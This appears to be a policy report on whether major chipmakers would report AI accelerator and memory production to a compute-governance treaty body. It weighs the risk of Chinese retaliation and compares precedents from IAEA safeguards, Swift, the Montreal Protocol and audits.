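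China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed organisations of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of making egregious statements about China, and of having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". It did not say which accusation applied to which organisation. Tom's Hardware pointed out that TechInsights is not a defence contractor and thought its work on Huawei was the main reason it was listed. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) noted that the listing came soon after TechInsights published a report on Huawei's Ascend 910C.

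Information-sharing is therefore the most likely cause. But TechInsights had published its findings, so we can't tell from this case whether China would have reacted the same way to a confidential report. China may also have wanted more to bargain with, since it announced sweeping controls on rare earths the same day, three weeks before Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan.

China also lost little by banning a laboratory, but a ban on SK Hynix would cut Chinese phone and computer makers off from one of the world's three big memory suppliers.

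### The orders against helping European investigators

China first used Decree 835 on 15 May 2026, to keep information from a European Union investigation into whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of airport and port scanners, had received unfair subsidies. The justice ministry objected that the EU was demanding "extensive and non-essential information within China from Chinese entities" and ordered people not to assist. The European Commission replied that its requests were standard (AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech*).

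In August the ministry issued a similar order about the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which was trying to buy a German electronics chain. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the EU had asked banks in China for a lot of information, some of it unrelated to the investigation (Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules*, 2026). The justice ministry threatened retaliation if the EU continued (Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*).

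These orders are the closest legal precedent for a ban on reporting. They protected Chinese companies under investigation, and the information was in China. An order protecting a foreign chipmaker's records abroad would go further. But the ministry could use the same argument if BIS or a treaty body demanded sales records from SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries, which are legally Chinese companies.

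China's commerce ministry issued the first order under the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, telling people not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies. It had waited more than five years to use those rules, while the justice ministry used Decree 835 within weeks.

### Micron and Nvidia

In May 2023 China's internet regulator said that products from the American memory maker Micron had serious security problems, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator published no technical evidence, and most observers saw the decision as retaliation for the American chip controls of October 2022. Micron estimated that the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk.

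Micron had also given American authorities information about Chinese competitors. Its complaints that a Chinese state-backed company had stolen its memory designs led to American criminal charges in 2018. But the regulator did not act until five years later, and the export controls are the more likely reason it acted. China could replace most of what Micron sold, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese companies make similar memory.

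China's competition regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls. Officially it concerned promises Nvidia had made when it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, but the timing suggests that American export controls prompted it. The regulator said in September 2025 that it had preliminarily found a violation. After the Busan summit, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, and an American official named Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

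In the other inquiry, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had features for tracking their location or shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers to put such features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, without announcing a formal ban.

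Here China acted because a chip might report to Washington, before anyone had shown that it did. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad could reasonably expect Beijing to object to the tracking software that Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use.

### How a dispute about Russia reached ASML

In July 2026 China added 14 European organisations to its export control list. Chinese companies may not sell them dual-use goods, and foreigners may not pass on such goods from China to them. The 14 included the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, a French drone maker and a Czech truck company. AP (2026) reported that China was retaliating because the day before, the EU had sanctioned 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies over the war in Ukraine.

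Sindlhauser Materials, a German company that makes materials for precision coatings and supplies ASML, was also on the list. It depends almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals. Sindlhauser risked going out of business within months, even though the German and Bavarian governments had helped it look for other suppliers and recycle material, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* (2026). Tom's Hardware said the official reason was dealings with Taiwan, but the commerce ministry's statement, in Global Times' *China blacklists 14 EU entities under export controls to safeguard national security*, cited the European sanctions.

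Officials told Bloomberg they believed China had spent a year and a half collecting information on Western supply chains and chose Sindlhauser to put pressure on ASML. That is plausible, since such a small company would otherwise be an odd choice. But the list also included several other makers of specialised materials and electronics, and China has never mentioned ASML as a reason.

In early October China offered to remove Sindlhauser from its list if the EU dropped its sanctions on the Yusha Group, a textile manufacturer from Hubei. The *Irish Times* had found that Yusha sent Irish-made antennas to a Russian company that was under American sanctions. Some EU governments were reluctant, according to UDN's *歐中磋商互撤企業制裁 涉艾司摩爾德國供應商*. The EU still lifted its sanctions on Yusha in late November. China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it was reviewing requests from unnamed European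 companies to leave its own list (UDN's *歐盟中國制裁企業「一換一」 艾司摩爾供應商有望解除管制*).

Neither ASML nor Sindlhauser is known to have done anything to provoke China. A company deciding whether to report should therefore not attribute all of its risk of Chinese punishment to reporting, because some of that risk comes from its government's policies and exists anyway. If ASML reported only because Dutch law required it, China might well retaliate against the Netherlands by targeting a company like Sindlhauser. That would slow ASML's supply of parts, and replacing a specialised material can require costly tests and new approval for production, as Defence24's *Chinese sanctions and their impact on European supply chains* (2026) explains.

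### What the companies have in China

SK Hynix has the most buildings and equipment at risk. By most industry estimates, its Wuxi plant makes between a third and two-fifths of its DRAM, and its Dalian plant makes between a fifth and two-fifths of its flash memory. If China closed both plants, SK Hynix would need years to replace them. But it makes HBM, the memory used in AI accelerators, in South Korea, so closing the Chinese plants would not stop the supply. Inspectors would care much more about the Korean plants, whose records China's data laws do not cover.

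China appears to tolerate some reporting. It has not publicly punished SK Hynix for telling Washington what equipment its Wuxi and Dalian plants need, probably because the plants would decline without imported machines.

ASML owns much less in China. Its China president, Shen Bo, said in 2023 that the company employed more than 1,600 people there and would have nearly 1,400 lithography and measuring machines, many of them older models, installed by the end of the year. Customers own those machines, so an asset freeze would tie up ASML's offices, spare parts and cash. The larger loss would be future sales and service contracts.

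China could also punish ASML's employees there. In March 2023 police detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates business partners for its clients. The authorities later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for collecting information without approval, and released the employees only in 2025. A 2026 decree also lets China bar its citizens from leaving the country if they break its export control or technology transfer rules. If ASML's engineers had to report on activity in Chinese plants, those who are Chinese citizens could be detained for something their employer had agreed to in The Hague or Washington. ASML could lower that risk by reporting only from its own shipping and maintenance records in the Netherlands.

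TSMC's Nanjing plant makes 16-nanometre and older generations of chips. Taiwan's economics ministry put the plant at about 3 percent of TSMC's total capacity in 2025. TSMC also has an older plant in Shanghai. Neither makes leading AI accelerators, and TSMC could survive losing both, though it would be expensive.

China may also treat a Taiwanese company differently because it considers Taiwan part of its territory. In 2021 it fined Far Eastern Group, a Taiwanese conglomerate, over matters such as taxes, fire safety and environmental protection, and a Chinese spokesperson warned that supporters of Taiwanese independence would not be allowed to make money on the mainland. TSMC could face inspections on similar grounds in Nanjing after a report that annoyed Beijing, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether the report had prompted them.

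### Rare earths and the truce

Raw materials give China its widest reach over chipmakers. In 2024 it mined 60 percent and refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). ASML's machines use strong magnets to move wafers quickly and precisely, and chip factories polish wafers with compounds of cerium, another rare earth. China also produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, according to American government estimates cited in Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

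The controls China announced in October 2025 were close to a Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes licence requirements for listed rare earth items from China and, from that December, for some items made abroad. Certain foreign-made magnets would have needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The commerce ministry would have decided case by case on licences for materials used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory, or the equipment for either. These categories cover the main businesses of ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix. China would also have learned from licence applications who was buying the materials and for what, which is some of the information an agreement's monitors would want.

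China suspended these controls under the Busan truce, first until 10 November 2026 and then until 10 January 2027. The controls applied to buyers everywhere, so that date matters to the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies as well as the American ones. The pause in China's ban on selling gallium and similar minerals to the United States lasts until 27 January. The truce leaves in place the licences China has required since April 2025 for seven rare earths, and the export ban on Sindlhauser. China's general licensing rules also remain, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA.

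The two sides may well extend the truce again, but each has complaints. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, wants China to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington considers an extension beyond 10 January (EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026)). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China says the chip rules that Washington announced just before the Shenzhen summit broke the two presidents' understandings. A company that started reporting in January 2027 could be punished as part of this larger dispute, and it would be hard to know how much the report had contributed.

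### What would hold China back?

China still needs the companies it would be punishing. It has no credible substitute for ASML's DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban* (2025). The European Council on Foreign Relations saw this as leverage for Europe and listed tighter controls on chipmaking tools among possible responses to Chinese pressure. Whether China stopped buying or Europe stopped exporting, ASML would lose sales, but China would lose machines its chip industry depends on. This dependence will protect ASML less as Chinese toolmakers improve. During a worldwide memory shortage, China would also struggle to replace SK Hynix's chips.

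China's choices so far fit this explanation. The companies and organisations it has hit hardest were ones it could manage without, such as TechInsights and American arms manufacturers. Micron lost only some of its customers. ASML still expected large sales in China after identifying its biggest Chinese customers to the House committee. China has announced no penalty against TSMC for its quarterly reports to Washington on some customers, although those reports are mostly about designers outside China.

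This is only partly reassuring. Officials can delay a customs clearance or tell Chinese buyers to look elsewhere without announcing it, so a lack of announced penalties does not prove that there were none. Also, none of these disclosures gave a foreign government a running count of activity inside Chinese plants.

China also often trades its punishments for concessions. It did so when it agreed to end the Nvidia and Qualcomm inquiries, suspended its minerals controls and offered to release Sindlhauser. A company might therefore not stay on a list for long if its home government was willing to make concessions. But the government would have to give up something it valued, as the EU did with its Yusha sanction, and next time it might prefer to ask the company to stop reporting.

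If China joined the agreement, the legal position would change considerably. Decree 835 is aimed at foreign measures that violate international law, and it would be hard to describe a duty in a treaty China had signed that way. The Data Security Law requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. According to Mondaq, China is also more likely to accept supply-chain checks if they follow a multilateral framework it belongs to.

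China already accepts some foreign checks on its territory. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges for American officials to visit Chinese companies and confirm how they use controlled goods. By 2022 the ministry had become slow to arrange these visits, and BIS warned that it might add companies it could not check to the Entity List. Visits then increased, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. China cooperated because its companies wanted the goods and its own officials controlled access.

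A compute agreement that included only the United States and its allies would give companies none of this protection. Decree 834 allows China to investigate countries and international organisations that it accuses of discriminating against Chinese supply chains, as People's Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* reported. China could treat a treaty body without Chinese members as such an organisation, and the chipmakers that supplied its data as participants in a foreign campaign against China. Even if China were a member, a report that exposed a Chinese company's hidden chips might bring tax inspections in Wuxi or cancelled orders for ASML. The parties would have to promise not to retaliate for honest reports, and China would have to approve in advance the release of data stored on its territory.

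## Would they report to a treaty body rather than to a government?

ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would probably send their records to a treaty body if their own governments ordered it, and probably not otherwise. A treaty binds the states that sign it, and the treaty body has no power over a company unless some country's law provides it. If the body asked TSMC for Nvidia's orders, TSMC would be bound by the same kind of contract that kept Samsung from naming its customers in 2021. The route the records take also matters, because everyone who handles them on the way can read them, and some can change them.

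### Three routes for the same figures

A company could report directly to the treaty body, or its home state could collect the figures and forward them. The production article in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would probably work the second way, since it puts every duty on states. Alternatively, an independent auditor could examine the company's books and pass on only totals.

| Route | Who can compel the company | Who sees customer names | Who can falsify or withhold |
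|---|---|---|---|
| Company files directly | Nobody, unless its home state's law gives the treaty body that power | The treaty body's staff | The company |
| Home state forwards | The home government | The home government, and the treaty body if the agreement asks for names | The company or the home government |
| Auditor passes on totals | The home government, if it makes audits compulsory | The auditor | The company or the auditor |

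There are few precedents for companies reporting directly to a treaty body. The nearest is the Euratom treaty, which requires companies that handle nuclear material to report it to the European Commission and lets the Commission inspect and punish them. In 1990 the Commission temporarily put a German fuel plant under an outside administrator after the plant sent enriched uranium to the United States without recording it. The Commission can do this because the treaty binds companies as well as states. It is hard to imagine the United States or China giving a shared organisation that much power over its own chipmakers.

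A company would also have a harder time getting compensation for a leak. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so if an official leaked Nvidia's orders, neither Nvidia nor TSMC could easily sue the treaty body.

A company that reports to its home government deals with an authority it already knows, and a domestic law overrides its confidentiality contracts. The drawback is that its government sees everything first. ASML might not mind, since the Dutch government has defended it against Washington. Taiwan's government showed little interest in this role in 2021, when it preferred not to know what TSMC had filed.

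### What suppliers tell the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons, has tried to get information from private suppliers since the mid-2000s. In December 2003 the world learned that Libya had a secret nuclear weapons programme, which had bought its equipment through a black-market network across several countries. The IAEA had noticed only weak signs of it.

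In November 2004 the agency set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade. Tarvainen, who ran it, writes in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that in 2006 the unit began asking states and companies about exports that a government had refused and purchase enquiries that a supplier had turned down. The idea is that a secret programme has to buy some sensitive goods on the open market, and some of its enquiries will reach honest suppliers. Those suppliers refuse, so the enquiry never appears in an export record, but they still have the email.

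Most of the information goes through governments. The programme is voluntary, and the IAEA arranges it with one state at a time and keeps the answers confidential. By the end of 2007 the agency had approached some 20 states, and several were providing information. Its staff had also proposed that its board ask every member state for such data, including information from commercial suppliers, but the committee that considered the proposal could not agree on any recommendation. Tarvainen gave no example of a hidden programme that the enquiries had exposed, but there may have been some, since the confidentiality would also cover successes.

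Another weakness of voluntary reporting by states is that a state with nothing to report looks the same as one that withholds information. The IAEA also runs a database of incidents in which nuclear or radioactive material was stolen, lost or trafficked. According to UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025), 32 of the 145 participating states submitted reports in 2024. Many of the others may have had nothing to report, but users of the database can't tell which.

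A similar programme would suit chipmakers quite well, because refused enquiries are probably the information they would most willingly share. TSMC loses no revenue by reporting a buyer it has already turned away. When TSMC dropped PowerAIR in early 2025, PowerAIR could have taken its designs to Samsung's foundry. Rival foundries have to be careful about exchanging customer lists, but a treaty body could pass on the warning. The programme would not have helped with Sophgo, because TSMC did not suspect the company until the dies were already in Huawei's processors. Reports of refused enquiries also would not show how many chips exist.

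The IAEA relies on states to declare quantities and compares their declarations with other sources. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows an analyst who checks a country's declarations against public trade records, looking at amounts, dates, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. If something does not match, the agency can question the state or send inspectors, within the limits of its agreement with that state. A treaty body for chips could check South Korea's declared memory exports to Taiwan the same way, although customs categories cover more than HBM.

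### Swift and the US Treasury

Swift is a Belgian cooperative, owned by banks, that carries payment messages between them. For more than four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it secretly gave the US Treasury records of those payments. This is the best-known case of a private company with a near-monopoly on sensitive data giving that data to a foreign government.

Swift kept copies of its messages in Europe and at a data centre in the United States, so an order served there could reach a payment between two European banks. The US Treasury started with subpoenas that its secretary, John Snow, later described as narrow. Swift answered that it could not search for individual people and, according to Snow, offered access to all its transaction records instead. Snow's account appears in *Pulling a Swift one?* by the campaign group Privacy International, which also cites a *Los Angeles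 Times* report that Swift's executives grew uneasy after about two years because they had only spoken assurances, and that stronger safeguards followed.

Swift did not tell the banks that owned it about the subpoenas because, it later explained, doing so would have broken its policy of not commenting on them. The banks found out from the *New York Times* on 22 and 23 June 2006, according to EDRi's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program raises privacy questions* (2006).

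That September, the Belgian Privacy Commission, the country's data-protection authority, concluded that Swift had broken European privacy rules (*Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data*, 2006). A group of EU data-protection authorities agreed. Swift (2006) replied that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory, and described itself as caught between Belgian privacy law and American counter-terrorism law. In December 2008 the Belgian authority decided that Swift was complying with Belgian law, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

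Swift then reorganised its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. American subpoenas could no longer reach them, so the United States had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a second one with stronger safeguards, which took effect that August. The second agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request.

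ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix all have American subsidiaries, so Washington could try the same method with any customer records those subsidiaries hold or can access. The companies could move the records, as Swift did, but Swift did so only after several years and a public scandal. Swift kept its customers, who had no real alternative for international payments. A chip designer that discovered TSMC had been reporting its orders would have similarly little choice today.

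The Swift case is less encouraging for a treaty. Swift gave the US government the data it asked for because an American court could punish a refusal, and a treaty body has no such court. Any government negotiating a compute agreement would also know that a company can secretly supply Washington with data for years.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals, and countries with one producer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to what a compute agreement would need. It phases out the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and spray cans. A fairly small number of companies made these chemicals.

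Under the Montreal Protocol, states report to the treaty's secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme runs. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* requires each state to report its production, imports and exports of each chemical the treaty covers. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency collects these figures from companies and lists the treaty duty among its reasons for doing so. American chemical companies therefore don't have to report to the UN themselves.

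If a country has only one producer, the national total is that company's output, and a rival could find it in the treaty's published tables. To prevent this, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11*, adopted at the parties' first meeting, lets a state mark its figures as confidential. The secretariat must then merge them with other states' figures before publishing, so that nobody can work out the confidential ones. It also publishes a world total for each chemical. Another party can see the confidential figures if it applies in writing and promises to keep them secret.

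Merging countries' figures would hide much less in the chip industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world makes 10 million AI processors a year and Taiwan makes 9 million of them. Even if the secretariat combined Taiwan's figure with those of South Korea and the United States, anyone who knew the world total and TSMC's rough market share could estimate the company's output to within a few percent. TSMC could probably accept that, since investors already make such estimates. It would worry more about reporting figures for each customer, which the Montreal Protocol does not require. The same rules could therefore support a cap on world chip production, but they would not help find out who has the chips.

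The reports do get some scrutiny. When Armenia asked to revise the figures that set its limits for one group of chemicals, the treaty's implementation committee found its evidence insufficient and would not approve the change, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

But the committee can only examine what states send. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use by Chinese foam makers. EIA (2023) writes that a nationwide crackdown in China quickly followed and emissions fell sharply. The Chinese government may not have known about the factories, in which case the errors in its reports were unintentional.

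Scientists caught this because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where distant instruments can measure it. Hidden accelerators give off heat, but satellites can miss it if the owner spreads the chips across small sites. Wrong reports would therefore be harder to detect under a compute agreement than under the Montreal Protocol.

### An auditor who passes on only totals

Before the Montreal Protocol, an American trade group asked CFC makers for their production figures, and twenty companies sent questionnaires directly to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant. The firm published totals going back to 1931 without revealing any single company's output (Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982)).

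The accountants put the uncertainty in the participating companies' totals at about 1 percent, based on the companies' own estimates of their errors. They stated that they had made no attempt to verify the questionnaires.

The figures for the rest of the world were guesses. The Soviet Union had published its output for 1968 to 1975, which grew by 18 percent a year, and the compilers assumed that this growth had continued. They put Eastern Europe's output at 15 percent of the Soviet figure and China's at zero. For 1981, these assumptions account for 213.5 million pounds, or 22 percent, of the document's world total of 990.4 million pounds of CFC-12, another of the chemicals. A voluntary audit of chipmakers could easily have the same problem, with good figures for TSMC and the Korean memory makers but only an assumed growth rate for China.

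An auditor with legal powers could do better by choosing its own samples and comparing test records with invoices. It would have to look for much smaller discrepancies than an ordinary financial audit does. Financial auditors commonly ignore errors smaller than about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which for TSMC would be roughly $3 billion. If TSMC earned $2,000 from each of the 21,000 missing accelerators in the earlier example, the total would be $42 million, which a financial auditor would have no reason to investigate.

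It also matters who hires the auditor. Swift hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to check how the US Treasury used Swift's data. The American Civil Liberties Union and Privacy International argued in a memo that Booz Allen was not an independent check. The complaint was reasonable whether or not Booz Allen did the job honestly, because the firm did a great deal of work for the US government. An auditor for chips would have to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments.

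If that were possible, TSMC would probably like this route best, because its customers' names would go no further than the auditor. But the treaty body would know that 21,000 accelerators were missing without knowing whom to ask about them. The agreement could let the auditor release the names once a gap passed a set size.

### Could inspectors cover Taiwan?

Taiwan cannot join a treaty through the United Nations because it lost its seat there in 1971. It also lost its place in the IAEA that year, but IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan ever since, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement for chips.

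The United States supplied Taiwan's early nuclear programme and inspected it under a 1955 agreement. In 1964 the IAEA took over the inspections through a three-way agreement with both governments. The successor to that agreement is still in use, and the IAEA published it as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972).

The IAEA keeps an inventory of equipment and material that came from the United States, together with any nuclear material that Taiwan produces or processes with them. Taiwan may not use anything in the inventory for a military purpose. The two governments have to notify the IAEA of new transfers, normally within two weeks of arrival, and Taiwan reports what it produces. If the parties disagree about an amount, the IAEA's calculation stands until they settle it. Both governments get a copy of the inventory every year.

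The United States gave up its own inspection rights over an item only while that item is on the list. If the IAEA can no longer do its job, the item comes off the list, American rights resume, and the IAEA may give the United States the information it needs to use them.

In 1998 Taiwan accepted the stronger inspection measures known as the Additional Protocol by exchanging letters with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *IAEA*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* records 68 person-days of safeguards work in the first half of 2025.

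Diplomacy involving Taiwan depends on careful wording. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The current nuclear cooperation agreement between Washington and Taipei is formally between the American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO, two offices that do the work of embassies.

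TSMC could fit well into a similar arrangement. The nuclear agreement covers American equipment and whatever Taiwan makes with it, and the foreign direct product rule is based on the same principle. A three-way agreement on chips could list TSMC's advanced plants and the accelerators they produce. Taiwan's legislature would then have to pass a law requiring TSMC to report.

Taiwan could join some agreements in its own right instead. It belongs to the World Trade Organization, alongside China, as a separate customs territory under the name "Chinese Taipei". It also applies rules from treaties it has not joined, such as the Montreal Protocol. A WTO record lists its import bans on ozone-destroying chemicals under its own regulation for that treaty.

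The nuclear precedent looks less encouraging in other respects. In 1988 Taiwan closed a research reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons. It did so at Washington's insistence, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of a weapons effort. Inspectors had already been visiting for years. Taiwan's cooperation has depended heavily on American pressure, and its cooperation with a chip agreement probably would too.

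China had good reason to welcome inspectors who would stop Taiwan from building a bomb. It would probably welcome a count of TSMC's output too, but it might object to a fallback clause that gave Washington all the information if the treaty body failed. Taiwan would worry that the treaty body's staff might pass plant layouts and customer lists to China. The IAEA lets a government refuse individual inspectors, and Taiwan would surely want the same right.

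### Who would vouch for SMIC, Huawei and CXMT?

Chinese chipmakers would have to report too. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors, Huawei designs and sells them, and CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, is trying to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If China's government collected their figures, it would also be vouching for them, and few people in Washington would accept that.

Comparing processor and memory figures would not help much in China, because the government could tell SMIC and CXMT to leave the same order out of their reports, and the remaining figures would still match. The comparison is useful for TSMC and SK Hynix partly because they answer to different governments. SMIC is a listed company and publishes how many wafers it ships and how busy its plants are, but not how many of those wafers became accelerators. Huawei is employee-owned and publishes even less about its chips.

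Could outsiders work out China's output from the machines it has bought? Here is a rough attempt, with invented round numbers apart from the 300 or so DUV machines that IO+ estimates are running in China. Suppose each machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year, an advanced wafer needs 40 exposures, and each finished wafer holds 30 working accelerator dies:

300 × 200 × 8,000 ÷ 40 × 30 = 360 million dies a year

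China is thought to make far fewer than that, because most of the machines are making other chips. The estimate is therefore an upper limit that is far too high to reveal a violation. Counting HBM would give a much lower limit, because American rules restrict HBM sales to China and CXMT is only starting to make its own. That count would have to come from CXMT or from people allowed to inspect its plants.

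China has let foreigners check Chinese companies' records under pressure. For more than a decade it kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors reviewed audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. This is one of the more hopeful precedents, although the files were financial and the companies wanted to keep their American listings. SMIC had already left the New York exchange in 2019.

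Nuclear safeguards are a worse model for China. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, accept inspections only as a voluntary offer. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, describes China's and Russia's safeguards as more limited than those of the other three. Neither country's Additional Protocol provides for the short-notice visits that inspectors use to look for undeclared work. If SMIC could offer some plants for inspection and keep others closed, that would defeat the purpose of monitoring.

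The United States faced the same complaint from its allies during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while American companies escaped inspection. To reassure them, the United States offered in 1967 to open its civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance (Federal Register, 2008). If Washington wanted inspectors in SMIC's plants, Beijing would surely ask for inspectors in Intel's and Micron's, and in TSMC's plant in Arizona.

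### Would China trust companies that also report to Washington?

TSMC already files quarterly reports with BIS, and SK Hynix needs American licences for its Chinese factories. Beijing would suspect that Washington could persuade the two companies to under-report chips for American customers. Memory-chip figures from Korean companies would not remove that suspicion, because South Korea is an American ally. Beijing would see TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as aligned with the United States, and Washington would likewise see SMIC and CXMT as aligned with China.

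China would still have reasons to accept the data. It has no better source for how many accelerators American companies receive. It could also punish a company it caught lying. SK Hynix and Samsung would take that threat seriously because they have invested heavily in Wuxi, Dalian and Xi'an, while TSMC has less to lose in China.

The parties could make the reports easier to accept by giving both governments the same figures at the same time, as the IAEA does with the Taiwan inventories. Customer names could stay with the treaty body's staff. China would probably also want to choose some of the records that inspectors check. China might still refuse, particularly if the United States kept BIS's separate reports to itself. The United States would be reluctant to share them because it uses them to look for Chinese front companies.

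### Company reports or inspectors?

Company reports are cheap and continuous, and they contain information an inspector cannot see by walking through a plant, such as yields, designs and orders from six months ago. To go undetected, false records would have to match the memory makers' deliveries, the designers' purchases and the invoices, across companies that answer to several governments. Reports also expose fewer manufacturing secrets than inspections, since a skilled inspector inside a leading plant might learn things a rival would pay heavily for.

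Inspections can also miss violations. Iraq was able to hide a weapons programme despite having a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA, because the agency concentrated on the material and activities that states declared. The IAEA cites this case as a reason for the stronger powers it adopted in 1997. Even with these, in 2024 it could confirm that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of 190 states, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

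But inspectors can examine the scrap, retest chips and arrive on a day the company did not choose, none of which is possible with a form. They also protect honest companies, because China has less reason to punish TSMC for a discrepancy that an inspector finds than for one that TSMC reports itself. And the companies have a poor record of detecting deceptive customers, as the Sophgo case showed.

Advanced AI processors and HBM are made and packaged at probably a few dozen plants worldwide, so a treaty body could afford to keep inspectors permanently at each one. By comparison, the IAEA's inspectors covered some 1,300 sites in 2024 with about 3,000 inspections, according to DevelopmentAid. Under the chemical weapons treaty, states already declare what their chemical plants make, and inspectors visit some of those plants, including ones in China.

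Most of the information from ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would come from reports sent through their home governments, with inspectors checking a sample of the underlying records. That would give a fairly reliable count of new accelerators from the main supply chain. Reports from SMIC, Huawei and CXMT would be very weak evidence without inspectors, because one government could arrange for all of them to agree. China would be very unlikely to admit inspectors if the United States and its partners refused them, so chipmakers on both sides would probably have to accept inspections. TSMC, SK Hynix and Washington could all find that a bigger step than additional reporting.
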